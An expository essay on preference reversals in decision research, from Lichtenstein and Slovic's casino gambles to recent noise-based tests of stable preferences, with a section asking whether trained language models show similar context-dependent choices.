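# Constructed preferences and preference reversals in people and in trained AI agents

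## What it means for a preference to be stored or constructed

A preference reversal is a change in how a person ranks two options when only the method of asking has changed. Psychologists have produced such reversals since 1971, at first with gambles and later with delayed payments, road-safety programmes and clean air. Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for it. Others reply that people have settled preferences and that the experiments measure them badly. The dispute now extends to language models, the systems behind AI assistants. Engineers train these models on human writing and judgements, and the models increasingly choose between options on someone's behalf.

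In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes two bets that he and his fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein offered to gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The P-bet gives an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The $-bet gives a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets yield an average gain of 9 chips per play. Suppose a gambler chooses the P-bet. The experimenter then asks for the lowest price at which she would sell a ticket to each bet, and she asks 8 chips for the P-bet and 14 for the $-bet.

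If she has a fixed ranking of bets and sums of money, her lowest selling price for a bet should be the sum she finds exactly as good as the bet. So 8 chips are as good to her as the P-bet, she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, and the $-bet is as good to her as 14 chips. Together, these imply that she prefers 8 chips to 14, which nobody does. Either her preferences are circular, or her prices and choices do not come from the same ranking. Risk aversion does not explain the inconsistency, because a dislike of long odds would give her a reason to pick the P-bet but should also lower her price for the $-bet.

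### What a single ranking requires

Economists define a preference as a relation between two options. Someone prefers tea to coffee if she takes the tea when she could have either. Such comparisons must meet two requirements to form a ranking. The first, completeness, means that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent between them. A man with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo has complete preferences if he can rank the two or call them equal. Being indifferent between the jobs is different from being unable to compare them. If he found them exactly equal, an extra 500 euros from Oslo would decide the matter, but if he could not compare them, he might still be unable to choose.

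Transitivity means that if someone prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, they also prefer apples to plums. People's preferences seem to follow this rule fairly well. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, 2026) starts from the premise that violations are rare and that researchers still argue over the reported ones.

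If an agent's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by giving preferred options higher numbers. For the apple, pear and plum, 3, 2 and 1 work, and so do 30, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. With gambles, the gaps between the numbers matter too. An agent who maximizes expected utility values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A coin flip between an apple and a plum is therefore worth 2 on the first set of numbers, the same as a pear, and 15.5 on the second, far more than a pear. The gaps now describe how the agent trades a risk of the worst outcome against a chance of the best. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences over gambles meet a few further axioms behaves as if it were maximizing such an average.

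Representing a person's preferences as a single order assumes that the order stays the same however it is observed. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, call this assumption procedure invariance. Someone who picks the red bicycle over the blue one, for example, should also name a higher price for the red one. They compare this to finding the heavier of two objects, which one can do by putting them on the two pans of a balance or by weighing each separately on a sliding scale. Everyone expects the two methods to agree. Choosing is like using the balance, and what they call matching is like using the sliding scale. In matching, a person fills in a value that makes two options equally attractive, such as the chance of winning $750 that would be as attractive as a 1 in 10 chance of winning $2,500. (If only average winnings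 mattered, the answer would be 1 in 3.) Naming a price for a bet is a kind of matching. A related condition, description invariance, requires the order to stay the same when the same facts are worded differently. A patient who accepts an operation described as having 90% survival should also accept it when it is described as having 10% mortality.

Regularity means that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the share of choices that go to an option already there. If 40% of diners order the fish when the alternative is steak, then at most 40% should order it once the kitchen adds chicken. Some diners may switch from fish to chicken, but those who would have ordered steak have no obvious reason to switch to fish.

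### Choices with noise in them

Taken literally, these conditions fail because people do not always make the same choice twice. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) report in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that when experimenters present the same pair of gambles twice, with similar average payoffs but different risk, participants typically switch in around 25% of pairs. In one experiment they describe, the economist John Hey had 53 people make the same hundred choices in five separate sessions, for real money. Only one of them gave identical answers in the last three sessions. Participants could not answer "equal", so some of the switching may have come from choosing at random between bets they liked equally.

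The usual repair keeps the utility function and adds noise. In a random-utility model each option has a fixed utility plus a random error, fresh on every occasion, and the person takes whichever total is higher. If the errors are independent and follow one convenient bell-like distribution (statisticians call it the extreme-value distribution), the probability of choosing A over B takes the logistic form:

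P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

The probability of choosing A depends only on the gap between the two utilities. With uA = 2 and uB = 1, the gap is 1 and the person takes A about 73% of the time. At a gap of zero she takes it half the time, and at a gap of 3, about 95%. The formula can also be used to estimate the gap from how often people switch. If every pair in those repeated-gamble experiments had the same gap, a switching rate of 25% would correspond to a gap of about 1.8, at which the person takes her favourite 85% of the time. On this reading, a person with a fixed ranking can still choose inconsistently quite often.

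Researchers often calculate an option's utility by multiplying each of its attributes by a weight and adding the results. The ratio of two weights is the tradeoff rate between those attributes. If each minute of commuting lowers a flat's utility by 0.05 and each euro of monthly rent lowers it by 0.01, the tenant would pay up to five euros more a month to shorten the commute by a minute.

Noise of this kind weakens these conditions but does not remove them. Regularity still holds if the utilities and errors for fish and steak stay the same when chicken is added, because fish can beat both rivals only on occasions when it beats steak. The logistic form also requires a good deal of transitivity, which was lacking in an experiment by Barbara Mellers and others that Rieskamp and colleagues describe. The gambles offered a 29% chance of $3 (A), a 5% chance of $17.50 (B) and a 9% chance of $9.70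 (C), so each was worth about 87 cents on average. A beat B 59% of the time and B beat C 72% of the time. The logistic formula therefore predicts that A should beat C about 79% of the time, but it did so only 51% of the time. (The experimenters asked how strongly people preferred one gamble to the other, and Rieskamp and colleagues use choice shares converted from those answers.) Mellers and a colleague explained the shortfall by similarity. B and C have nearly the same odds, so people comparing them look mainly at the prizes, and B's is much larger. If that is right, the weight a person gives the prize depends on which pair she is comparing, and no single list of utilities with this kind of noise will reproduce her choices.

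The formula has nevertheless spread well beyond economics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar formula as the most common model of human choice in machine learning. In that model, the probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its expected utility, and a single parameter sets how noisy the choices are, from completely random to always maximizing expected utility. With two options and the parameter set to 1, the model reduces to the logistic formula. More recently, researchers have fitted random-utility models to the choices of language models to test whether a utility function describes those choices too.

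### Two views of where an answer comes from

A preference is stored if it already exists when someone asks about it, and constructed if the person assembles it when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic opens his paper with an old joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used to illustrate the disagreement about human preferences. One baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says they are nothing until he calls them. The first two represent versions of the stored view, in which people either read their existing values with some error or know them directly. The third represents the constructed view.

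The two views differ on what should happen when the question changes. Suppose researchers ask our gambler to choose between her bets, to price them, and to rate them out of 100. On the stored view, she consults the same ranking each time. Her answers will sometimes disagree, mostly when the bets are close, but averaging over many repetitions should bring the three methods together. The errors should also go both ways, with some people choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher and others doing the opposite, though one error can be more common if one method is noisier than another. On the constructed view, the direction of the disagreement is predictable from the method, because asking for a price draws attention to different features of a bet than asking for a choice does. More repetition would then measure the different rankings more precisely without bringing them together.

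Preference reversals are compatible with the stored view if choices reveal a person's real ranking and prices distort it. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is wrong in a predictable direction, but the person standing on it still has a weight. Anyone who defends the stored view this way must explain why choice is the accurate measure, and the reversal alone doesn't show this. Slovic makes the point about the word "overpricing", which researchers use when a person names a price for a bet and then prefers that sum to the bet. The label means that the price and the choice disagree, but it doesn't establish which of them, if either, is the true preference.

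A choice that changes with context is not always evidence that the preference was constructed. Suppose a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails. If enough diners did this, their choices would violate regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Yet their stored tastes may be fixed. They may have switched because they learned something about the kitchen, since one that can prepare snails can probably cook a good steak.

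The constructed view is also narrower than its slogans suggest. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments, environments and gambles. People can still have settled preferences about familiar things like coffee. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports violations of procedure invariance in judgements about sacrificing some people to save others, and concludes that people construct moral judgements too, at least sometimes. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, went furthest and suggested that people have many goals with no common measure, so there may be nothing for them to maximize. That is a claim about what people should do as well as what they do, and preference reversals alone do not establish it.

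### The same question for trained models

A language model starts with pretraining, in which engineers adjust a large neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model simply continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers train it on examples of good answers and commonly also on comparisons, in which human raters, or other models standing in for them, choose the better of two answers. From those comparisons they often train a reward model, a second network that scores answers so that the logistic formula reproduces the raters' choices. The assistant then learns to produce answers that score highly. Training with a reward model therefore assumes that people have fixed utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this assumption, partly because they hold that people construct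 their preferences from reasons and values.

One question is whether models trained on human data inherit human context-dependence. Such a model might rank two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them, as people sometimes do with gambles, or it might switch its choice when a third option is added. It might learn this from its training text or from human raters. It might also have context-dependence of its own that only resembles the human kind, such as a habit of picking whichever option comes first.

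We can also ask what such behaviour would tell us about a prediction, common among people who worry about advanced AI, that capable agents come to act on one fixed utility function. On this prediction, an agent with several objectives would collapse them into a single utility. For example, a delivery-planning agent might have two objectives, saving time and saving fuel. Before collapse, it might burn an extra litre to save four minutes when its instructions mention customers first, but refuse the same trade when they mention costs first. After collapse, it would burn the litre whenever that saved more than, say, ten minutes, under either wording, as if it were minimizing minutes plus ten times litres. The rate at which it trades fuel for time could still vary with the quantities involved (fuel may matter more when the tank is nearly empty), but it could depend only on the outcomes, not on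 the wording of the instructions.

The usual reason for expecting context-dependent preferences to collapse into a utility function as an agent becomes more capable is that inconsistent tradeoffs leave the agent open to a money pump. This is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to where it began with less money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rational agency requires a utility function at all. Evidence that today's models have context-dependent preferences would not immediately settle the disagreement, because an agent could start with such preferences and lose them as it becomes more capable.

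## Choosing one gamble and putting a higher price on the other

A pair of bets might use a roulette wheel with 36 numbers. The P-bet has 28 winning numbers and pays $10, and the $-bet has 3 winning numbers and pays $100. Neither can lose money, and their average winnings are close, at $7.78 and $8.33. In a standard experiment, people first choose between the bets in each pair and later name a selling price for each bet on its own. Many choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher, while few choose the $-bet and price the P-bet higher.

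Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted this pattern from one of their earlier studies. In that study, people's choices between gambles and their ratings of how attractive a gamble was had depended mostly on the probabilities, while their prices had depended more on the sums they could win or lose. Lichtenstein and Slovic reasoned that they should therefore be able to design a pair of bets for which the same person would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

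### Three experiments with students

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a P-bet, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a $-bet, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both of these examples are worth about $3.95 on average. After roughly an hour of other work, the students named a selling price for each bet. They had chosen the P-bet about half the time, yet 70% of them never priced a P-bet above the $-bet it was paired with. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the $-bet in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet.

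The students were not simply indifferent between the bets. They also marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average mark was 3.06 when they chose the P-bet and later priced it higher, and 3.10 when they chose the P-bet but later priced the $-bet higher.

The second experiment asked for buying prices, because people usually demand more to give up a bet than they would pay to get it, and this might have caused the reversals. The results partly supported that explanation. Students in the first experiment had priced the $-bets at $3.56 above their average worth, while buyers priced them slightly below it. Reversals in the predicted direction became less common and the opposite kind more common, but 46 of 66 students still had a higher rate of the predicted kind. Utility theory allows some reversals with buying prices, as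 Lichtenstein and Slovic point out, because a buyer who loses the bet is also poorer by what she paid for it, but it allows none with selling prices, where reversals were more frequent.

Only 14 men took part in the third experiment. Each received long individual instructions and played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Each man made every choice and named every price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to reconsider.

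To encourage participants to state their true prices, the experimenters used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. The participant names his lowest selling price for a bet, and a wheel then generates a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells at the offer. Otherwise he keeps the bet and plays it. Suppose a bet is worth 5 points to him. If he asks for 7 and the offer is 6, he keeps a bet worth 5 when he could have had 6 points. If he asks for 3 and the offer is 4, he sells a bet worth 5 for only 4. Asking for exactly 5 avoids both mistakes. He can't get a better offer by asking for more, because his price has no effect on the offer.

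Even so, 11 of the 14 reversed in the predicted direction at least once. The experimenter then tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after he described a money pump, in which he would sell them the $-bet at their own high price, swap it for the P-bet they preferred, and buy that back at their own lower price. The remaining two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. One man said he used "two different models" to choose a bet and to price one.

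### The casino

Students playing for a few dollars may not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972, published in a journal in 1973), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. For ten weeks, a professional dealer ran the game on the casino's balcony, using a computer screen to display the bets and a roulette wheel to settle them. Players bought 250 chips with their own money and chose what each chip was worth. The 44 people who finished at least one game included seven Las Vegas dealers, a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. A complete game took between one and four hours.

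Each game had ten pairs of favourable bets, which gained money on average, and ten pairs of unfavourable ones, which were mirror images of the favourable bets. Players chose between the bets in each pair and played their choices, and then priced all 40 bets separately. With the favourable bets the casino players behaved much like the students:

| Setting | Chose the P-bet | After choosing the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | After choosing the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher |
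|---|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 51% | 83% | 6% |
| Students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 53% | 51% | 27% |
| Students, real bets, selling prices | 57% | 56% | 11% |
| Casino players, real favourable bets, selling prices | 47% | 81% | 10% |

The unfavourable bets tested two mundane explanations for the high prices people put on good $-bets. People might ask for a lot out of a trader's habit, or because they enjoy gambling and want to keep the bet and play it. For a bad bet, the player names what he would pay to be rid of it, so someone who wanted to play would offer little. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that players would instead focus on the $-bet's large possible loss and offer too much to avoid playing it. After choosing the $-bet from an unfavourable pair, players did price it as the worse bet 76% of the time.

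That last figure is less secure than those for the favourable bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic left out pairs in which a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one, because they expected people to think differently about bets they liked and bets they disliked. This removed 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs. In 134 of those, the player had priced the $-bet above the P-bet, the opposite of what the predicted reversal requires. Including them would have weakened the asymmetry. The same rule removed only 46 of the 530 favourable pairs, so it affects those figures much less.

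Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the cause of the reversals was cognitive and not a lack of motivation. The stakes were real but not high. Nobody chose the $1 or $5 chips on offer, and players used 5-cent chips in 32 of the 53 complete games. The largest loss, though, was $82.75, which was a good deal of money in 1972.

### Two economists try to make it go away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott thought that better experiments would eliminate the effect. In the abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." Their possible explanations for the earlier results included that participants did not care about imaginary money, were indifferent but unable to say so, or treated a request for a selling price as an invitation to bargain.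 Grether and Plott also listed as a possible explanation that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, who have a reputation for deceiving people.

Grether and Plott paid one group according to how their decisions turned out and gave another a flat fee. They let participants say they did not care which bet they played, and varied how they asked for prices. The reversals persisted. They are usually measured by how often people who chose the P-bet price the $-bet higher, and by that measure they were more common in the group playing for money.

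This mattered because Grether and Plott had designed the experiments to remove the effect and reported that they could not. Collins and James (2015) also describe the phenomenon as robust to Grether and Plott's changes in method. Economists who wanted to keep the assumption that each person has a single preference ranking now had to look for an explanation other than carelessness among the student subjects.

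### Circular choices or wrong prices

The prices might have been accurate and the choices circular. Someone might prefer the $-bet to $9, $9 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. She would then truthfully price the $-bet above $9 and the P-bet below it, and truthfully choose the P-bet over the $-bet. Her preferences would violate transitivity, but they would not depend on how anyone asked about them.

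Regret theory, which economists developed in the early 1980s, allows for preferences like these. It assumes that people choosing between options anticipate how they would feel if the one they turned down had done better. The appeal of a bet therefore depends on the alternative, and a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If regret theory explained the reversals, economists could drop transitivity and keep procedure invariance.

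Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the explanations by adding a sum of cash to each pair of bets. Suppose a woman chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but asks $8 for the P-bet and $13 for the $-bet. The experimenters also have her choose between each bet and $9, a sum that lies between her two prices. If her prices are right, she should take the $-bet over the cash and the cash over the P-bet. Her answers can come out in four ways:

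| $-bet or $9? | P-bet or $9? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $-bet | Takes the $9 | Her choices are circular and her prices agree with them |
| Takes the $9 | Takes the $9 | She overpriced the $-bet |
| Takes the $-bet | Takes the P-bet | She underpriced the P-bet |
| Takes the $9 | Takes the P-bet | She overpriced the $-bet and underpriced the P-bet |

In the second row, for example, she asks $13 for a bet and then chooses $9 over it. Her three choices are consistent with each other (she ranks the cash first, then the P-bet, then the $-bet), so only her price conflicts with them.

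Most reversals came from how people priced the bets. As Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) summarize the diagnosis in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, intransitivity accounts for perhaps 5% to 10% of reversals, overpricing of the $-bet is the main cause, and underpricing of the P-bet is a smaller one. Tversky and colleagues concluded that reversals were mainly failures of procedure invariance, so regret theory could not be the main explanation.

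Tversky and colleagues also had to address a technical objection to the random-offer mechanism. Naming a price under that mechanism amounts to choosing a complicated lottery, in which the person sometimes gets cash and sometimes plays the bet. Stating her true price is guaranteed to be her best strategy only if she follows the axioms of expected utility. A person with a definite ranking who broke one of those axioms might therefore misstate her price. To avoid this problem, they used a simpler payment rule. They picked a pair of bets at random, and the participant had a 50% chance of playing the bet she had chosen and a 50% chance of playing the one she had priced higher. Her prices could now affect her winnings only through their order, and the reversals still occurred.

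Loomes and Pogrebna see a drawback in this rule. If only the order of the prices matters, participants have no reason to get the size of the prices right, so it is risky to infer from them how much a participant overpriced a bet, or even whether she did. They also note that regret theory predicts circular preferences only for some amounts of money. A participant whose preferences are circular at $11 would look transitive if the experimenters offered $9. The share of reversals due to intransitivity could therefore be larger than in the 1990 figures.

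Loomes and Pogrebna's own experiments avoid both problems and support much the same conclusion. They inferred what each bet was worth to a person from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. With these values, the classic reversals largely disappeared, and those that remained were small. When the same people named prices under the random-offer mechanism, the reversals came back strongly. Tversky and colleagues found that people underpriced P-bets, whereas Loomes and Pogrebna found that people overpriced every kind of bet. But if circular choices were the main cause of the reversals, the reversals should have survived when every answer was a choice, and they mostly did not.

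### Why a price favours the long shot

The 1971 explanation was anchoring. A person who likes a bet and has to price it starts from the amount she could win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards for the chance of losing. People tend to adjust too little. This hardly matters for a P-bet such as a 99% chance of $4, where she needs to take off only a few cents, but for a $-bet such as a 33% chance of $16 she should take off most of the prize. One student defended his price for a $-bet by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, although he had only 7 chances in 36 of winning. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point, since she can compare odds with odds and prizes with prizes.

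In the casino paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed a more general principle, that people give more weight to information when it is in the same units as the answer. A used-car buyer working out a counteroffer might give the asking price too much weight and the mileage too little. Tversky and colleagues called this scale compatibility. Because a price is in dollars, people give a bet's dollar amounts more weight when pricing it than when choosing between bets.

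A simple model of contingent weighting, in which the weights depend on the kind of answer required, shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a person scores each bet as follows:

score = log(probability of winning) + w × log(prize)

Here w is the weight of the prize relative to the probability. When w = 1, she ranks bets by average winnings. For the roulette bets that opened this section, the P-bet is 9.33 times as likely to win and the $-bet's prize is 10 times as large. In base-10 logarithms, the P-bet's advantage in probability is 0.97 and the $-bet's weighted advantage in prize is w. So she ranks the P-bet higher when w is below 0.97 and the $-bet higher when w is above 0.97.

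Now suppose that w is 0.8 when she chooses and 1.2 when she names a price. (These weights are invented for the example.) When choosing, she compares 0.97 with 0.8 and takes the P-bet. When pricing, she compares 0.97 with 1.2, so the $-bet comes out ahead. We can also calculate the sum of cash that has the same score as each bet:

| | P-bet: 28/36 chance of $10 | $-bet: 3/36 chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
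| Cash equivalent with the choosing weight (0.8) | $7.30 | $4.48 |
| Cash equivalent with the pricing weight (1.2) | $8.11 | $12.61 |

Changing the weight raises the P-bet's value by 81 cents and the $-bet's by more than $8. The P-bet is so likely to win that its value stays close to its prize whatever weight she uses, but the $-bet's value depends heavily on how much she discounts the prize for the poor odds. If she were offered $9 in cash, she would choose it over either bet, a pattern that Tversky and colleagues identified as overpricing of the $-bet. Each of her two rankings is complete and transitive, but they fit different utility functions.

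The 1971 buying-price experiment provides direct evidence that the weights differ between choosing and pricing. Across its 49 pairs, the size of the $-bet's prize relative to the P-bet's was correlated with how many students priced the $-bet higher (0.55) but not with how many chose the P-bet (−0.03). Possible losses affected choices but not which bet students priced higher. Students chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet had the larger possible loss, compared with 34% when the P-bet did. This is hard to explain with the simplest form of scale compatibility, because losses are also in dollars and so should have counted for more in the prices too. Anchoring on the prize fits better, and some students ignored the loss entirely when they talked about their prices.

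Reversals between payments at different dates support the compatibility explanation. Tversky and colleagues found that people would choose a smaller, earlier payment over a larger, later one, yet put a higher price on the later one. These payments involve no chance, so theories about attitudes to risk cannot explain the result. Compatibility can, because naming a price draws attention to the size of the payment and away from the delay. Slovic also describes gambles for non-cash prizes, such as a dinner for two or a cinema pass. Reversals were markedly less common with these, as one would expect if reversals arise partly because the price and the prize are in the same units.

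### Choosing by the most important attribute

Compatibility mainly concerns how people set prices. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's work on contingent weighting suggests that choosing has a separate bias. In one of their problems, a transport ministry is considering two road-safety programmes. Under the first, 500 people a year would die in traffic accidents, at a cost of $55 million for the programme. Under the second, 570 would die and the programme would cost $12 million. About two thirds of those asked to choose took the first programme, which saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million.

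Other participants did a matching task, in which they filled in one missing number out of the four to make the two programmes equally attractive. Suppose the cost of the first programme was missing and a participant wrote $30 million. She thinks 70 lives are worth an extra $18 million, so at the first programme's actual cost of $55 million she should prefer the second. Only about 4% of the answers implied a preference for the first programme, which most people picked when asked to choose.

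The prominence effect is the tendency for the more important attribute to have more influence on a choice than on a match. Most people consider lives more important than money, for example, so a person choosing between two options that differ in both can take the one that is better on lives, which is easy to do and easy to defend. In matching, she has to give a number that would make the two options equally good, so she has to decide how much money a life is worth to her.

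Compatibility alone cannot explain this result. Participants sometimes had to fill in the number of deaths, and compatibility should then have made them give lives more weight than they do when choosing. The safety programme results also support Slovic's doubt about the word "overpricing". If people give too much weight to the most prominent attribute when they choose, the choices used as the standard in the 1990 diagnosis are biased too. In the gambles, the most prominent attribute may be the probability of winning, in which case choosing would favour the P-bet, while pricing favours the $-bet.

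### The order of the questions people ask themselves

Contingent weighting describes a change in weights but doesn't explain the mental process behind it. Query theory, which the psychologist Eric Johnson and his colleagues developed in the 2000s, offers one explanation. They propose that a person values something by asking herself a series of questions, such as "what is good about this?" and "what is wrong with it?", and answering them from memory. The task influences which question comes first. Retrieving answers to the first question makes answers to the next one harder to retrieve, so she recalls more reasons in response to the first question, and those reasons have more influence on her final valuation.

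Johnson and his colleagues tested this on the endowment effect, the finding that people who own a mug ask more for it than others will pay. Participants listed their thoughts as they settled on a value. Owners tended to begin with reasons for keeping the mug, and potential buyers with reasons for keeping their money. When the experimenters had people list these kinds of reasons in the opposite order, the gap between owners' and buyers' prices largely disappeared.

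Query theory suggests that people pricing a gamble first consider how much they could win, while people choosing between gambles first consider which is safer. Similarly, one of the 1971 participants said he had chosen the bet more certain to produce some points, but assessed the $-bet differently when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something." This is only an anecdote, and the mug experiments do not test gambles. But query theory has an advantage over a list of weights because it predicts that an experimenter can change a person's valuation by changing the order of their thoughts, even when the object and the type of answer stay the same.

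### From reversals to constructed preferences

When Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote up the casino study, they suggested that the strain of combining odds and payoffs may push people into shortcuts that "do an injustice" to their "underlying system of values". This is still a version of the view that people have stored preferences, which they had not yet rejected.

By 1990 Tversky was openly saying that decision makers do not always have well-defined preferences and often construct them when asked (*Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky 1990). *Anomalies* (Tversky and Thaler 1990) explained to economists that different ways of asking can change the relative weights of an option's attributes and so produce different orderings of the options.

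In 1995, Slovic set out the full argument that people often construct a preference when they are asked about it. Ways of asking that should be equivalent give different rankings, and the differences run in a predictable direction. Money, careful instruction and experience of gambling do not remove these differences, and circular choices account for few of them. If each way of asking produces its own ordering, it is unclear in what sense the preference existed beforehand. In his account, people use whatever strategy suits the task. They may anchor on a number and adjust it, go by the most important attribute, ignore features that the options share, or look for further reasons until one option seems clearly better.

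The experiments support the claim that people use different strategies for choosing and pricing more strongly than the claim that they have no ranking beforehand. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people's choices were highly regular, and so were their prices, even though the two disagreed. This fits Slovic's account, in which each task sets off its own orderly process, but it also fits the view that people have a stored ranking, which their choices reveal and their prices distort. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that stable preferences measured with noise could account for many of the published discrepancies.

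The 1971 interviews also fit both readings. Nine of the eleven men changed an answer after the experimenter pressed them on the inconsistency. They may have been correcting a mistake about what they had wanted all along, or deciding what they wanted for the first time. The two who would not change anything are harder to explain if preferences are stored, since they understood that their answers conflicted and stood by both.

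## Whether noise can explain reversals without unstable preferences

Suppose that 60% of a group mildly prefer the P-bet, 40% prefer the $-bet, and nobody's preference ever changes. People make mistakes, so their choices match their preferences 90% of the time and their prices only 55% of the time. The P-bet then wins 58% of the choices, with 54 points coming from people who prefer it and 4 from people who prefer the $-bet but choose wrongly. By the same arithmetic, it gets the higher price only 51% of the time. This gap arises only because prices are noisier than choices, and more noise moves any majority closer to an even split. An experimenter who saw the gap might wrongly conclude that the method of asking had changed people's preferences.

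This example doesn't yet match the classic results. If errors in choosing and pricing are independent, about 46% of those who choose either bet will price the other higher. In the Las Vegas casino, 81% of those who chose the P-bet priced the $-bet higher, but only 10% of those who chose the $-bet priced the P-bet higher. Noise can produce figures like these too, if choices are noisier than prices. Suppose every casino player slightly preferred the $-bet, chose it 53% of the time and priced it higher 86% of the time. The reversal rates would then be 86% and 14%. On this reading, the players' prices reflected their preferences fairly accurately, while their choices were nearly random.

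### How large a gap noise allows

O'Donoghue and colleagues work out which combinations of choices and valuations are possible if preferences are stable. In their model, each person's value for a gamble is the sum of money she finds exactly as good as the gamble. When she chooses between the gamble and another sum, she compares that sum with her value plus a random error. When she states her value, she reports it plus a different random error, which may typically be larger or smaller than the error in her choices.

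If the errors only have to average zero, any combination is possible. Someone who values a gamble at $10 might say $11 nine times in ten and $1 the tenth time. Her errors average zero, yet nine of her ten valuations put the gamble above $10.50, even though she would rather have the $10.50. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore assume that errors are symmetric, so that an answer is as likely to be too high by a given amount as too low by that amount. Each person's choices must then favour the option she really prefers at least half the time, and so must her valuations.

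Symmetric errors can make a group choose one option more often but value the other higher more often, which they can't do, on average, to an individual with a stable preference. Suppose half a group prefers the safer option and always chooses it, but is equally likely to value either option higher. The other half prefers the riskier option and always values it higher, but chooses at random. The group then chooses the safer option 75% of the time and values it higher 25% of the time, although nobody's preference has changed. This gap of 50 percentage points is the largest that symmetric errors allow.

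Further assumptions narrow the range. If the size of people's errors is unrelated to what they prefer, the example in the last paragraph is impossible, because it required the people who preferred the safer option to be the ones with noisy valuations. If people's preferences are also spread symmetrically around the group's average, the option that wins most of the choices must also win most of the valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues call the combinations of choices and valuations that remain possible the attainable set.

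O'Donoghue and colleagues checked two collections of experiments against these sets, counting each pair of options shown to a group as one experiment. The first collection has 323 experiments from earlier research, nearly all of them on classic preference reversals. The second has 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of experiments in the first collection and 80% in the second. The table shows how often they could reject stable preferences at the usual level of statistical significance.

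| Assumptions added to stable preferences | 323 earlier experiments | 424 recent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and valuations have identical errors, so their rates should be equal | 56% | 56% |
| Errors are symmetric | 3% | 0% |
| Errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| As above, and preferences are symmetric around the average | 20% | 12% |

The first row is the traditional test, which assumes that choosing and pricing are equally noisy, though nobody had established this. In the last row, 45% of the earlier experiments and 23% of the recent ones fell outside the attainable set, but many were close enough to its edge that chance differences in who took part could explain the result.

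The test does not show that preferences were stable in the other 80% or 88%. Even under the strictest assumptions in the table, the attainable set covers half of all possible combinations, so an experiment's results can easily fall inside it even if preferences are unstable. The casino results fall inside it. The P-bet won 47% of the choices and about 14% of the price comparisons, and since both figures are below half, the test cannot reject stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues also point out that their test has little power to detect instability.

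### Matching each person's choices to her valuations

The 424 recent experiments allow stronger tests because they link each person's choices to her own valuations. One test uses people who were offered a choice between a gamble and roughly the sum at which they had valued it. If valuations are noisy, these people should lean slightly toward one option. Suppose a group values a gamble at $30 on average and one member values it at $20. Part of the difference is probably error, so her real value is probably between $20 and $30. If she is offered either $20 or the gamble, she should take the gamble more often than not.

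When the amount on offer was below the group's average valuation, people in this position should therefore have taken the safer option less than half the time. They took it 55% of the time, in 1,748 cases. When the amount was above the average, they took it 63% of the time, which is consistent with stable preferences.

The strongest test assumes that both preferences and errors follow normal distributions. Under this assumption, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated a group's average value for a gamble once from choices and once from valuations, then tested whether the two estimates were equal. They ran the test on 84 groupings of experiments, each built around one valuation task and answered by about 815 people on average. They rejected equality in 77% of the groupings with one statistical method and 82% with another.

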